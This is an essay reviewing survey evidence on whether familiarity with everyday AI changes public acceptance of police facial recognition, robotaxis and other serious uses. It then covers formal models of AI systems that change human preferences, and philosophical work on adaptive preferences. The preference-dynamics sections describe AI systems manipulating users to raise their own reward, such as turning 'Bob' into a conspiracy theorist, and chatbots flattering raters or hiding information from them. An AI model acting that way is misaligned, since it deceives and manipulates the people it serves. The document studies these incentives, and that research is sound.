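If unlocking phones with facial recognition normalizes police surveillance, people who unlock their phones this way should view police use more favorably, and concern should fall as the technology spreads. The best data for checking this come from *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute. In November and December 2022, the two British research institutes surveyed 4,010 adults about 17 uses of AI, including three kinds of facial recognition. Awareness was highest for phone unlocking, which 93 percent had heard of. Sixty-two percent had personal experience of it, compared with 59 percent for facial recognition at border control and 12 percent for police surveillance.

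Yet 86 percent called police use of facial recognition beneficial, almost the same as the 87 percent for border control. At least 74 percent of respondents called police use beneficial without reporting any experience of it. The age differences count against the explanation that they carried over a good opinion from using it on their phones. Only 23 percent of people aged 75 and over had unlocked a phone with their face, compared with 67 percent of younger adults. But people aged 65 and over were more likely than younger people to think the benefits of facial recognition outweighed their concerns.

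Older people might trust the police more, which could hide a small effect of phone use. The institutes have published their data, and everyone who answered the questions about policing also answered those about phones. Researchers could therefore check whether people who unlock their phones this way view police use more favorably than others of the same age.

The technology's purpose seems to matter more than its familiarity. In the 2022 survey, 77 percent said it would help police identify wanted criminals and missing people faster. A separate British study, described in *Public wary of private companies using facial recognition data to tackle crime* (Horton, 2024), found that 85 percent were comfortable with police using it to check identities at the border. But more than half were concerned about police and private companies sharing biometric data, such as facial images, to tackle crimes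 like shoplifting.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* reports the institutes' late 2024 survey of 3,513 people. By then, 90 percent had heard of police facial recognition and 91 percent called it beneficial. Concern had also risen, as it had for all six uses of AI that the institutes asked about again. The average net score for police use, calculated as each person's rating of benefit minus their rating of concern, fell slightly from 1.23 to 1.17. The normalization argument can explain why more people saw benefits, but not why more were concerned.

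The two samples differed in composition, so the institutes treat these changes only as signs of a trend. They also dropped the questions about phones and borders, so it is impossible to tell whether opinion of the convenient uses changed first. In 2024, 39 percent of the public were concerned about police use, compared with 57 percent of Black people and 52 percent of Asian people. The convenience of a phone does not remove the reason for concern among people who think the police are more likely to wrong them.

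The normalization argument could still hold if familiarity raised support before surveys began measuring it. British people had lived with security cameras for decades before anyone asked them about facial recognition, and this may have made them favorable from the start. In 2019, around 70 percent supported its use in criminal investigations, according to the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). Most people also wanted limits on it, including on police use, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology*. In the Home Office's own survey of January 2025, 64 percent supported police use in general. The questions differed, but there is no sign of a large rise in support.

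The examples the Home Office gave respondents also described AI assistance rather than delegation, because the software suggests a match and an officer decides what to do about it.

### Robotaxis before and after service began

The clearest change in opinion was in San Francisco. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports two polls of the city's voters on whether driverless vehicles should be allowed to carry passengers there. Support rose from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025, and strong opposition fell from 35 to 16 percent. GrowSF is an advocacy group that announced the result under the headline *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025), but it compared answers to the same question, and the change is far too large to be chance.

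However, the first poll doesn't show what people thought before robotaxis arrived. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, launched its commercial service in San Francisco in 2023, according to the city's announcement *Mayor Lurie Welcomes Autonomous Vehicles to Market Street*. GrowSF says incidents involving Cruise, another robotaxi company, contributed to early scepticism, so part of the later increase may have been a recovery from an unusually low point.

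When GrowSF asked supporters for their reasons, 30 percent said the vehicles were safer than human drivers and 18 percent said the service was dependable or efficient. Only 9 percent mentioned convenience or availability. These answers suggest that people learned from how well the cars performed, but they don't rule out habituation, because few people would explain an opinion by saying they had got used to something.

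Nationally, opinion moved the other way. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that drivers became less comfortable with the idea of riding in robotaxis, although they became more comfortable with fully automated trains. Being willing to ride in robotaxis is different from supporting having them in a city. Even so, the contrast makes it unlikely that national news or growing goodwill toward AI explains the change in San Francisco. Local experience of the service is a more likely explanation.

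Acceptance of robotaxis also appears to be higher where they already operate. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports a survey of more than 3,000 consumers in which 52 percent of those living where Waymo operated thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34 percent elsewhere. About 30 percent of parents in Waymo areas would let their children ride in one, compared with 12 percent elsewhere. But people in these areas may have been more favorable before Waymo arrived, since a company has good reason to start where it expects customers.

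To measure how a robotaxi service affects people's willingness to ride, researchers need a survey from before the launch, and Denver has one. While Waymo was preparing to start there, 58 percent of voters who had never ridden in a robotaxi said they were unlikely to, and 32 percent said they probably would, according to Axios' *Poll* (2026). Repeating the question after a year of service, in Denver and in a similar city without robotaxis, would separate the effect of the service from differences between cities and from national trends.

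Robotaxis can operate in a city without gaining most residents' confidence, as they have in Los Angeles. In USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines*, a survey of 1,280 county residents in spring 2026, only 9 percent rated self-driving vehicles safe from accidents. That was the lowest figure for any form of transport, although the 12 percent for Uber and Lyft was not significantly different. More residents, 23 percent, thought self-driving vehicles were safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17 percent for Uber and Lyft. Only 5 percent had used a robotaxi in the past year, so most of these opinions came from people who had only seen or heard about the cars.

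### How much riders differ from other people

Riders are much more favorable to robotaxis than non-riders, but they chose to ride and may have been more favorable beforehand. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) and *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) report national surveys from early 2026. *Skepticism to Advocacy* (JD Power, 2024) covers five cities with robotaxis and a national sample. *Trust in the wild* (Guirado, Oum and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 811 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. The table gives the percentage of each group with a favorable answer.

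| Survey | What people said | Riders | Non-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | Extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car | 40 | 5 |
| Batur and Pendyala | Comfortable riding alone in one | 72 | 21 |
| JD Power | Confident in self-driving vehicles | 76 | 34 in cities with robotaxis; 20 nationally |
| Guirado and colleagues | Trust the vehicles to be safe | 82 | 43–45 |

In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 7 percent of adults had ridden in a self-driving car. Of these riders, 72 percent felt comfortable, compared with 21 percent of non-riders. Self-selection could account for the whole gap if people who already felt comfortable were roughly eight times as likely as everyone else to take a ride. Comfortable riders made up 5.0 percent of all adults (0.07 × 72) and comfortable non-riders made up 19.5 percent (0.93 × 21), so about 20 percent of comfortable people had taken a ride (5.0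 / 24.5), compared with 2.6 percent of everyone else.

A difference that large is plausible. In the same survey, people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as people aged 65 and over, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education. ITS Digest, reporting on JD Power's first robotaxi study, described riders as early adopters of new technology. Waymo's own *Seeing is believing* has an even more serious selection problem. It bases its argument that knowledge makes people more accepting on a survey of Phoenix residents who already described themselves as informed about self-driving technology and favorable to it.

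The mix of people in a survey can also distort a regional total. Guirado and colleagues report that 61 percent of their Bay Area sample trusted the vehicles, compared with 13 percent nationally. But 376 of the 811 people in the sample (46 percent) were passengers, and 82 percent of passengers trusted the vehicles, compared with 44 percent of everyone else. If only 10 percent of the region's residents were passengers, the same answers would give a total of about 48 percent (0.10 × 82 + 0.90 × 44).

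Even the non-riders in that sample were far more trusting than the country as a whole. Choosing to ride can't explain this, because the keenest people would have become riders, leaving the less keen among the non-riders. Seeing robotaxis every day may have reassured people, but Guirado and colleagues acknowledge that Bay Area residents may have been different to begin with. Among passengers, 45 percent worried about the system malfunctioning, compared with 63 percent of pedestrians and cyclists, while about 55 percent of every group worried about unpredictable human behaviour. We would expect this pattern if people learn from results, since passengers on a smooth ride learn something about the car and much less about other drivers.

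*Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023) came closer to isolating the effect of a ride, with interviews of 161 people before and after they took an automated shuttle on an open road in Dunedin, Florida. An unsatisfactory ride could make people's attitudes more negative, and their views on sharing the road with shuttles as a driver or pedestrian worsened more than their views on riding in them. Experience therefore doesn't always increase acceptance, though interviews before and after a single ride can't show whether the change lasted.

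In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four Americans wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and just as many wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. Despite their greater confidence, people who had ridden in a self-driving car were about as likely to want these safeguards as people who hadn't. The polls also didn't cover whether riders would accept AI decisions about loans or parole. The change in San Francisco is evidence that people can come to accept a serious use of AI where they see it working, but not that this acceptance carries over to other decisions.

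### Whether familiarity protects against backlash

In three well-known cases, the public turned against a system. In 2017, Toronto and an Alphabet subsidiary announced a plan to use sensors and AI in part of the city to improve decisions about energy, parking and waste disposal. Residents, activists, academics and journalists objected to the surveillance, and the partners abandoned the plan after three years of debate. During the pandemic, the UK's education department drew widespread criticism for an algorithm that predicted students' exam grades, and withdrew it. In the Netherlands, officials used a biased algorithm to look for child benefit fraud, and thousands of families were falsely accused. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

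None of these cases directly tests whether routine use of AI assistants protects a system from backlash, because all three happened before ChatGPT. However, people had used other algorithms for years, such as those that choose films and social media posts. British students had probably used these as much as anybody, but they still didn't accept the grades an algorithm gave them. Many people already used facial recognition to unlock their phones in 2020, when Amazon, Microsoft and IBM pulled back from supplying it to American police amid public concern.

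The cases are also a biased sample, because journalists and researchers have more reason to write about systems that cause an outcry. They therefore can't show how often a familiar system stays in use after a failure. They do suggest that people's general familiarity with algorithms does little to prevent an outcry when one harms identifiable people.

San Francisco residents already knew Waymo's self-driving cars when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 percent of the city on December 20, 2025. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at darkened intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve at least 63 of them. City supervisors held a hearing the following March. In a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, reported in Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco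 residents really think about Waymo cars*, 42 percent still called self-driving cars a good thing, 18 percent were negative and 39 percent had mixed feelings.

That 42 percent isn't directly comparable with GrowSF's 67 percent, because GrowSF asked whether to allow the cars and offered no "mixed" option. The two results agree if about two-thirds of the people with mixed feelings would allow the cars, so the gap doesn't show that the blackout destroyed support. The evidence is consistent with familiarity having limited the damage, but it can't establish that because the same question wasn't asked before and after the blackout.

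The kind of failure may affect public acceptance more than familiarity does. A stalled car blocks a street for a few hours, while a false fraud accusation can ruin a family. San Franciscans could also weigh the cars' failures during the blackout against many ordinary trips that had gone well, but falsely accused Dutch families had no similar record of good service from the algorithm.

### Attitudes to AI in more and less democratic countries

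*Democracy and AI Acceptance*, a working paper by Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), suggests a different kind of habituation. It combined a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy scores and found that people in less democratic countries were more accepting of AI, trusted it more and considered it more trustworthy.

For each additional point in a country's democracy score, average acceptance of AI was 0.133 points lower. Controlling for people's knowledge of AI, confidence in using it and training reduced the difference to 0.034 points, about a quarter of its original size. Adding age, sex, education and national income raised it to 0.046 points. The difference remained statistically significant for acceptance and perceived trustworthiness, but not for trust. These estimates use 11 variables to compare only 47 countries, so different controls could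 easily change them.

Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who repeatedly experience opaque decisions may get used to them and become less likely to demand explanations. This is a conjecture, because the study didn't measure how often anyone had experienced such decisions. The conjecture is also about getting used to unaccountable institutions, which is different from getting used to AI by writing emails with it.

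They offer two other explanations that would produce the same result. People in less democratic countries may have learned to defer to authority, or they may defend the institutions they live under and extend that tolerance to AI. Some respondents may also be afraid to criticize a technology that their government promotes. Economic development could also play a part, since emerging economies were more favorable to AI than others, and accounting for democracy reduced that gap by 35 to 40 percent, leaving most of it unexplained.

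The researchers found the same pattern with democracy scores from 2017, before the recent growth of AI, so that growth is unlikely to have produced the relationship by weakening democracy. To test the habituation conjecture, researchers would have to follow people as their government became more or less open, or compare people in the same country who had different experiences of official decisions.

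### Spread by institutional decision

A serious use of AI can spread because the public comes to accept it, but an institution can also adopt it without any change in public opinion. Every police force in England and Wales can already use facial recognition to compare an image, such as one from a security camera, with custody photographs in the Police National Database. Yet when the Home Office surveyed 3,920 people in January 2025, only 25 percent had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use of the technology, and 11 percent had never heard of it.

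When the Home Office described these searches, 97 percent of respondents called them at least sometimes acceptable. They were asked after police forces had adopted the system, so their answers can't explain why the forces adopted it. Acceptance also depends partly on trust in the police. Among people who trusted the police completely, 81 percent supported police facial recognition, compared with 30 percent of those who didn't trust them at all.

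Institutions can also find a serious use for something people agreed to for an ordinary reason. The Nation's *Americans Are Finding New Ways to Join the Surveillance State* describes American police searching driving licence and passport photographs with few restrictions. A person who was photographed for a driving licence may have contributed to a police database without knowing it, so her participation is not evidence that she accepts police searches.

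The British surveys suggest that such systems can spread even as the public grows more concerned about them. In 2022, 19 percent of people had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits, compared with 18 percent in 2024, although public services were adopting more technologies of this kind. Concern about this use rose from 44 to 59 percent over the same period.

Even in San Francisco, where opinion of driverless passenger services became more favorable, the commercial launch came before that change. In September 2023, 51 percent of voters opposed allowing the services, but Waymo launched its commercial service that year. Support was 67 percent in 2025, too late to have been the reason for the launch.

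## The formal problem of serving preferences that AI changes

A developer trying to follow local opinion on robotaxis in San Francisco would have reached opposite conclusions from the 2023 and 2025 polls, and the service itself probably caused part of the change in opinion. Computer scientists have tried to formalize the general problem of what an AI system should do for people if its own actions change what they want.

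### How public preferences enter AI systems

Chatbot developers rely heavily on ratings. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the scores match the raters' choices. In the usual formula, the gap between two scores sets the odds:

log(chance of picking A / chance of picking B) = score of A − score of B

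If the scores use natural logarithms, an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73 percent of comparisons. The developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls this a "static snapshot of preferences" because the scores stay fixed once the developer has collected the ratings.

The snapshot also covers only the people who did the rating. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which this kind of training moved chatbots closer to the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people. A rater who prefers one draft of an email to another also has not said whether AI should decide who gets parole.

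Some developers ask the public for principles instead. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public deliberate on the rules a chatbot should follow, and the developer trains the chatbot to criticise and revise its answers using those rules. A model trained this way showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests. But the rules still reflect what the participants thought at the time.

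Governments can also consult surveys when they write rules on where officials may use AI. The Home Office's survey on police facial recognition, for example, recorded opinion in January 2025. If ministers based a law on that survey, the law would reflect that month's answers until someone amended it.

More frequent ratings and surveys would keep records of people's preferences current. But if using AI has changed people's answers, each new record also includes the previous system's effect on those answers.

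### A model with changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out a model in which this can happen. It builds on the reward function, a numerical statement of what a person wants, which gives a number to each thing a system might do. Standard methods assume that a person has one reward function and that it never changes. The new model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

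- **States** (*s*) describe the world outside the person, such as who runs triage at the local hospital.
- **Cognitive states** (*θ*) cover everything in the person that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- **Actions** (*a*) are what the system can do.
- **A transition function** gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action.
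- **Reward functions** (*R<sub>θ</sub>*) give the person's evaluation of each action, with a separate function for each cognitive state.

The fourth part is the important change, because it lets an action alter the person as well as the world. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its total value in the eyes of someone in cognitive state *θ* is

value of the policy under *θ* = expected sum of *R<sub>θ</sub>* over all steps

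In one example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and the theories at −100. Seeing the theories makes him a believer who rates them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system's score is the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, then over three steps it gets 30 by leaving him alone and 100 by showing him theories each time (−100 + 100 + 100), so it does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

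Bob before the change and Bob after it disagree about which policy is best, and the model does not specify which of them the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous. They define a policy as influencing a person if it makes the person's reward functions develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition includes both teaching and manipulation.

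### Eight notions of alignment, applied to hospital triage

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each a different way to choose the preferences that a system should serve. An invented example shows how much the choice matters. At first, people value a year of AI triage in hospitals at −5 and a year of human triage at +5. After four years of using AI assistants for emails and travel, they value AI triage at +8 and human triage still at +5. Without the assistants, their preferences would have stayed the same. The example treats the public as one person, an extension that Carroll and colleagues suggest but do not develop.

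The table compares four plans over ten years. The assistants themselves have a small value for everyone, enough to break a tie but too small to show in the totals.

| Plan | Total by initial preferences | Total by changed preferences | Total by the preferences people hold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistants, human triage | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Assistants, human triage | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Assistants, AI triage from year 5 (late rollout) | −10 | 68 | 68 |
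| Assistants, AI triage from year 1 (immediate rollout) | −50 | 80 | 28 |

Each notion then selects a plan.

| Notion | Preferences that judge each year | Plan selected |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those people hold that year | Late rollout |
| Final reward | Those people hold at the end | Immediate rollout |
| Initial reward | Those people held at the start | Assistants, human triage |
| Natural shifts reward | Those people would have held that year without the system | Assistants, human triage |
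| Constrained real-time reward | Those people hold that year, but the system may not influence them | No assistants, human triage |
| Myopic reward | Those people hold now, and only the present year counts | Late rollout |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set |
| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | Every set people could come to hold; none may rate the plan below inaction | Assistants, human triage |

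Real-time reward favours systems that make people easier to satisfy, even though judging each moment by what people want at that moment sounds respectful. In the example, late rollout beats human triage by 18 points only because people changed their minds. Each year of AI triage after the change scores 3 points more than a year of human triage, so ten such years would make up for a persuasion campaign that lowered the total by 30 points. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in a class of simple cases, if a changed person can be given a higher average reward, influence becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead. The notion also assumes that an 8 from people after the change means the same as an 8 did before it, which philosophers and economists dispute. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to this notion.

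Final reward is even more permissive and selects immediate rollout, because it counts only whether people approve in the end and ignores the four years in which they dislike AI triage. Carroll and colleagues consider the standard way of training chatbots on ratings to be similar, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Without precautions, a chatbot trained this way can score well by flattering raters or hiding information from them.

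Initial reward prevents the rollout here, but it can also keep people from dropping views they would otherwise have outgrown. If the public had initially had an unfounded fear of AI triage, a system serving that preference would have an incentive to maintain the fear. Initial preferences can also favor harmful influence. In another example from the paper, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition persuades him to write poetry, and he comes to hate the life that results.

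The natural-shifts reward accounts for opinions that would have changed anyway, such as after news about hospital waiting times. But it gives no credit when AI helps people reach better preferences than they would have reached alone. It also requires an estimate of what people would want without the system, which is hard to make once nearly everybody uses AI.

Constrained real-time reward rules out any influence on preferences. In the example, it forbids the email assistants too because they change what people want, even though people like them and humans would still run triage. In most of the cases that Carroll and colleagues tested, following this notion meant doing nothing.

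Myopic reward gives the system no motive to plan a change in preferences, because the system considers only the present. The result is still the late rollout. The system offers assistants because people like them this year, and introduces AI triage in the fifth year because people prefer it by then. This is the closest of the eight to the habituation worry, because public preferences shift without anyone intending it.

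Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right preferences, but the designer has to decide which those are. Humans keep running triage if the designer picks the initial preferences, and AI takes over at once if the designer picks the changed ones.

### Requiring approval before and after the change

Carroll and colleagues designed the last notion, Pareto-unambiguous desirability, to avoid choosing between preferences. A plan must do at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. The system then picks a plan from those that pass, such that any other passing plan that does better under one reward function does worse under another. The rule never adds ratings from different reward functions, so it doesn't need a common scale for a person's preferences before and after they change.

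For a year of triage, the test is short:

- By initial preferences, AI scores −5 and humans score 5, so the rollout fails.
- By changed preferences, AI scores 8 and humans score 5, so the rollout passes.

The rollout has to pass both tests, so the rule blocks it. The rule would block it even if people came to value AI triage at 80, because the initial −5 would still be below 5.

Suppose instead that the same people changed their minds for a better reason. Over the same four years, hospitals ran careful trials, published the failures as well as the successes, and found that AI triage missed fewer emergencies than nurses did. People read the results and moved from −5 to 8. Both tests come out the same as before, so the rule also blocks a rollout that people support because they have learned something true.

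More data on what people want would not solve this. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers as in Bob's case to describe Diana, a tired woman whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges before she exercises and is glad of them afterward. Many readers will want the system to leave Bob alone but will be less sure about Diana, although the two cases are mathematically identical. A designer therefore needs information from outside the model, such as why the person changed, and a view on which reasons make a change legitimate. Philosophers have proposed several tests for legitimacy.

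The rule's result also depends on what counts as inaction. Before a rollout, inaction means that humans keep running triage. If a hospital has already switched to AI and treats current practice as inaction, a proposal to bring back human triage has to pass the same two tests. It passes by initial preferences (5 against −5) but fails by changed ones (5 against 8), so under the rule the AI system now stays in place.

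### Unstable judgements about kidney patients

The triage example assumes that people have definite preferences at each date. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how stable such preferences are over a few days. They asked participants which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient with eight facts, including years of life gained, number of dependent children, alcohol use and past violent crimes.

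The study was designed to have five sessions of 60 comparisons each, with up to three days between sessions. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a new order each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed all the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

When people saw the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient and less consistent when the facts favored different patients. People who weighed more facts also changed their answers more often.

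These rates matter when comparing two surveys of the same people. If a person departs from their usual answer at random 20 percent of the time, two of their answers will differ 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). At 6 percent, they will differ 11 percent of the time. So between about a tenth and a third of people could appear to have changed their minds when nobody had. But these random changes can't explain a rise in average acceptance that continues year after year.

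Keswani and colleagues also trained three kinds of model to predict people's choices. Two learned from one person's answers at a time, and their error rates were much higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. The gap was 16 percentage points for one of these, based on the formula developers use for chatbot ratings. The third, a language model trained on everyone's answers together, had a gap of 5 points but made more errors for every group. For the least stable participants, predictions also tended to get worse as the answers the model had learned from got older, even within two weeks.

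Some of the changes may have been improvements. Many participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, either because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. A developer might want to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but both can produce the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. The participants were laypeople judging hypothetical patients, so doctors making real decisions may be more consistent.

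### Separating beliefs from preferences

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on the model of Carroll and colleagues. Kanwal and Tran object that Pareto-unambiguous desirability would often recommend doing nothing, and they regard some influence as unavoidable. Their version lets a system pursue a person's well-being within five limits. The system should avoid setting the person's short-term wants against their deeper values, limit how much it changes their preferences, avoid making factual errors worse, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. The person should also endorse the outcome afterwards.

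The model also records beliefs separately from preferences, so it can treat honest learning differently from habituation. Suppose people always wanted triage to miss as few emergencies as possible, and the hospital trials only changed their beliefs about who does that better. The limit on changing preferences wouldn't apply, because their preferences stayed the same. It would apply if people came to like AI triage through familiarity alone. But a system has to infer both beliefs and preferences from what people say and do, and the kidney study shows how hard that is.

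Two of the limits fit the triage example poorly. The person's endorsement depends on their preferences at the end, so people who have got used to AI would endorse the rollout. The limit on changing preferences adds up, at each step, how far people's preferences are from what they would otherwise have been. If the value of AI triage stays 13 points higher for six years, the total is 78. A lasting change therefore eventually exceeds any fixed allowance, even if everyone is glad of it. Kanwal and Tran leave the size of the allowance open and formalise only a single user.

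### Models of a whole public

Two recent papers do model many people at once. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a group of users who all learn from one language model while the model learns from them. Each user has some private evidence about a fact, such as how often AI triage is right. The users treat the model's view as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own views, so they count the same evidence again and again. The group becomes confident in a false belief if

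number of users × model's trust in each user × each user's trust in the model > 1

where a trust of 1 means giving another's view as much weight as one's own. With 100 users, it is enough for both kinds of trust to be slightly above 0.1. For very large groups the condition isn't as easy to meet as it looks, because trust in each member tends to fall as a group grows.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of this in records of real chatbot use. The variety of ideas in users' messages dropped after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower, which fits the feedback loop, but in some cases variety increased. The theorem concerns beliefs that can be true or false, so it doesn't cover someone who knows exactly how accurate AI triage is and now objects to it less.

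Tomašev and colleagues model values instead, in a simulated population of 1,000 people who each have a personal assistant. People influence one another, and they also adapt to changing conditions. Each assistant keeps a record of its user's values, which lags behind the user, and pulls the user back toward that record. For one user and steadily changing conditions, the user's values trail behind by

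lag = (*α* + *λ*) / (*λ* × *w*) × speed of change

where *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast it updates its record, and *w* is how fast the user adapts. With the paper's standard settings (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull, the lag would be 20 steps.

In this model, AI slows changes in values, while habituation would speed up one such change. If AI triage came to deserve acceptance, these assistants would delay that acceptance. The paper also considers assistants that pull everyone toward a fixed set of values chosen by the developer, which is closer to a company whose products make people more accepting of AI. Under the standard settings, an assistant that gives the developer's values as much weight as the user's leaves the user halfway between the developer's values and those that suit the user's own circumstances, even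 if users never talk to one another.

In the model, adapting to current conditions counts as good, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights. The model also leaves out births and deaths, so it can't represent AI becoming normal as a new generation grows up with it.

*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) examines ways to combine the preferences of many agents in a network. Under some of its rules, an agent whose rewards double in size has twice the influence on the result, while under others the agent's influence stays bounded. If the agents stood for citizens, the first kind of rule would give enthusiasts more say as their enthusiasm grew, even if nobody else changed their mind.

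Carroll and colleagues compare rules for choosing between one person's earlier and later preferences, but neither Qiu and colleagues nor Tomašev and colleagues do so for a public. Treating the public as one person hides disagreement. If a fifth of people still value AI triage at −5 and the rest value it at 11.25, the average is 8, and serving that average would override that fifth's preferences. Applying Pareto-unambiguous desirability to each citizen separately would instead let any one of them block the rollout for everyone.

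## Arguments over whether acceptance shaped by routine use should count

Models of changing preferences can show what a system would do if it served the opinions people held before a change or those they hold afterward, but not which opinions it should serve. Philosophers argued about that choice long before AI assistants existed, mostly in work on poverty and oppression, and American judges have faced a version of it in cases about police surveillance.

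Suppose 30 percent of a country's adults accepted AI parole decisions before AI assistants became common, and 55 percent accept them now. Surveys so far have shown no such rise, but if one occurred, the justice ministry would have to decide how much weight to give the new majority, and so would any developer whose system follows public preferences.

### Counting what people want now

The case for taking the 55 percent at face value starts from the idea that people discover what they want partly by acting. Kanwal and Tran review a long line of research that takes this view. For example, the philosopher John Dewey held that goals emerge during an activity and that people adjust them as they see the results. If so, someone who rejected AI before using it was partly guessing, and her later opinion is based on more experience.

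An official who sets her answer aside also has to claim to know her mind better than she does. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, gives an example of how disrespectful that can be, even when a preference has an ugly history. Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult, she is free of them but still loves the game and would feel its loss deeply. Forbidding her to play because her parents exploited her would add to the harm.

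Earlier opinions do not obviously deserve more authority than later ones. A ministry that stuck to the old 30 percent figure would hold people to views they have dropped. Carroll and colleagues found the same weakness in serving initial preferences.

If only present opinion counts, a company or government could manufacture the approval it needs, just as a system could win Bob's approval by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. The philosopher Richard Holton states the problem more generally in his preface to a later edition of Elster (1983), *Sour Grapes*. If people's preferences adapt without limit, whatever anyone does will satisfy them, so telling a government to satisfy them gives it no guidance. In practice, a developer would only need preferences to adapt enough to win over a majority.

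This objection applies to only some of the opinions that a developer has influenced, depending on how the developer influenced them. Few people would object if a hospital helped to build the approval it needs for AI triage by publishing honest trials. The argument from experience is also limited, because it supports people's opinions only about things they have experienced. Someone who has used an AI assistant to write good emails for two years can learn a good deal about email assistants but almost nothing about using AI in parole decisions.

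### Discounting preferences that fit the available options

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, made the best-known case for discounting some preferences. His example is the fable of the fox who can't reach a bunch of grapes and decides they are sour. In the title chapter of *Sour Grapes* (reissued in 2016), he asks why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice if circumstances have already shaped those wants. The fox's indifference is a poor justification for keeping the grapes from him, because he stopped wanting them when he became convinced he couldn't have them. Yet someone who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in it. By the same reasoning, a state that closed its parole board couldn't defend the closure by pointing out that people had stopped asking for hearings.

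Elster called such wants adaptive preferences. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, who judge societies by what people are able to do and be, object to them for a different reason. As Breakey describes it, they argue that adaptive preferences lead people away from things that are objectively good for them and hold back reform in developing countries. Adaptive preferences can also lead people to report more wellbeing than their circumstances warrant, according to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*.

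The philosopher Serene Khader rejects Elster's view that adaptive preferences are unconscious and irrational. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and that the person might give up after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Khader also warns against mistaking a choice among bad options for what somebody wants overall. A prisoner who prefers an instant computer score to a two-year wait for a hearing may not prefer computers to people.

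As a remedy, she proposes that public institutions deliberate with the people concerned about what would improve their lives. This answers the charge of paternalism better than ignoring what they say. But the reviewer doubts that a reasonable choice among bad options shows an adaptive preference, since there may be nothing wrong with the preference itself.

These arguments fit habituation to AI less well than they seem to. The fox adapts to being unable to have something, whereas the woman with the email assistant has lost nothing and has only got used to something new. Khader and Nussbaum are also concerned with people whose preferences leave them worse off, such as a prisoner who has stopped hoping for a hearing. A voter who grows comfortable with AI parole decisions will probably never face one. Her opinion may still be poor evidence of what is just, but not because she has adapted to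 deprivation.

Another, more general reply is that every preference has causes. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation is bad for autonomy but finds Elster's explanation of why inadequate. Elster contrasts adaptation, a "purely causal process", with deliberately shaping one's own character to suit one's circumstances. Colburn points out that deliberate shaping has causes too, so having causes can't be what makes adaptation bad for autonomy. He also rejects the explanation that adaptation is bad because it is unconscious, since that would make an ordinary desire for food or sleep suspect.

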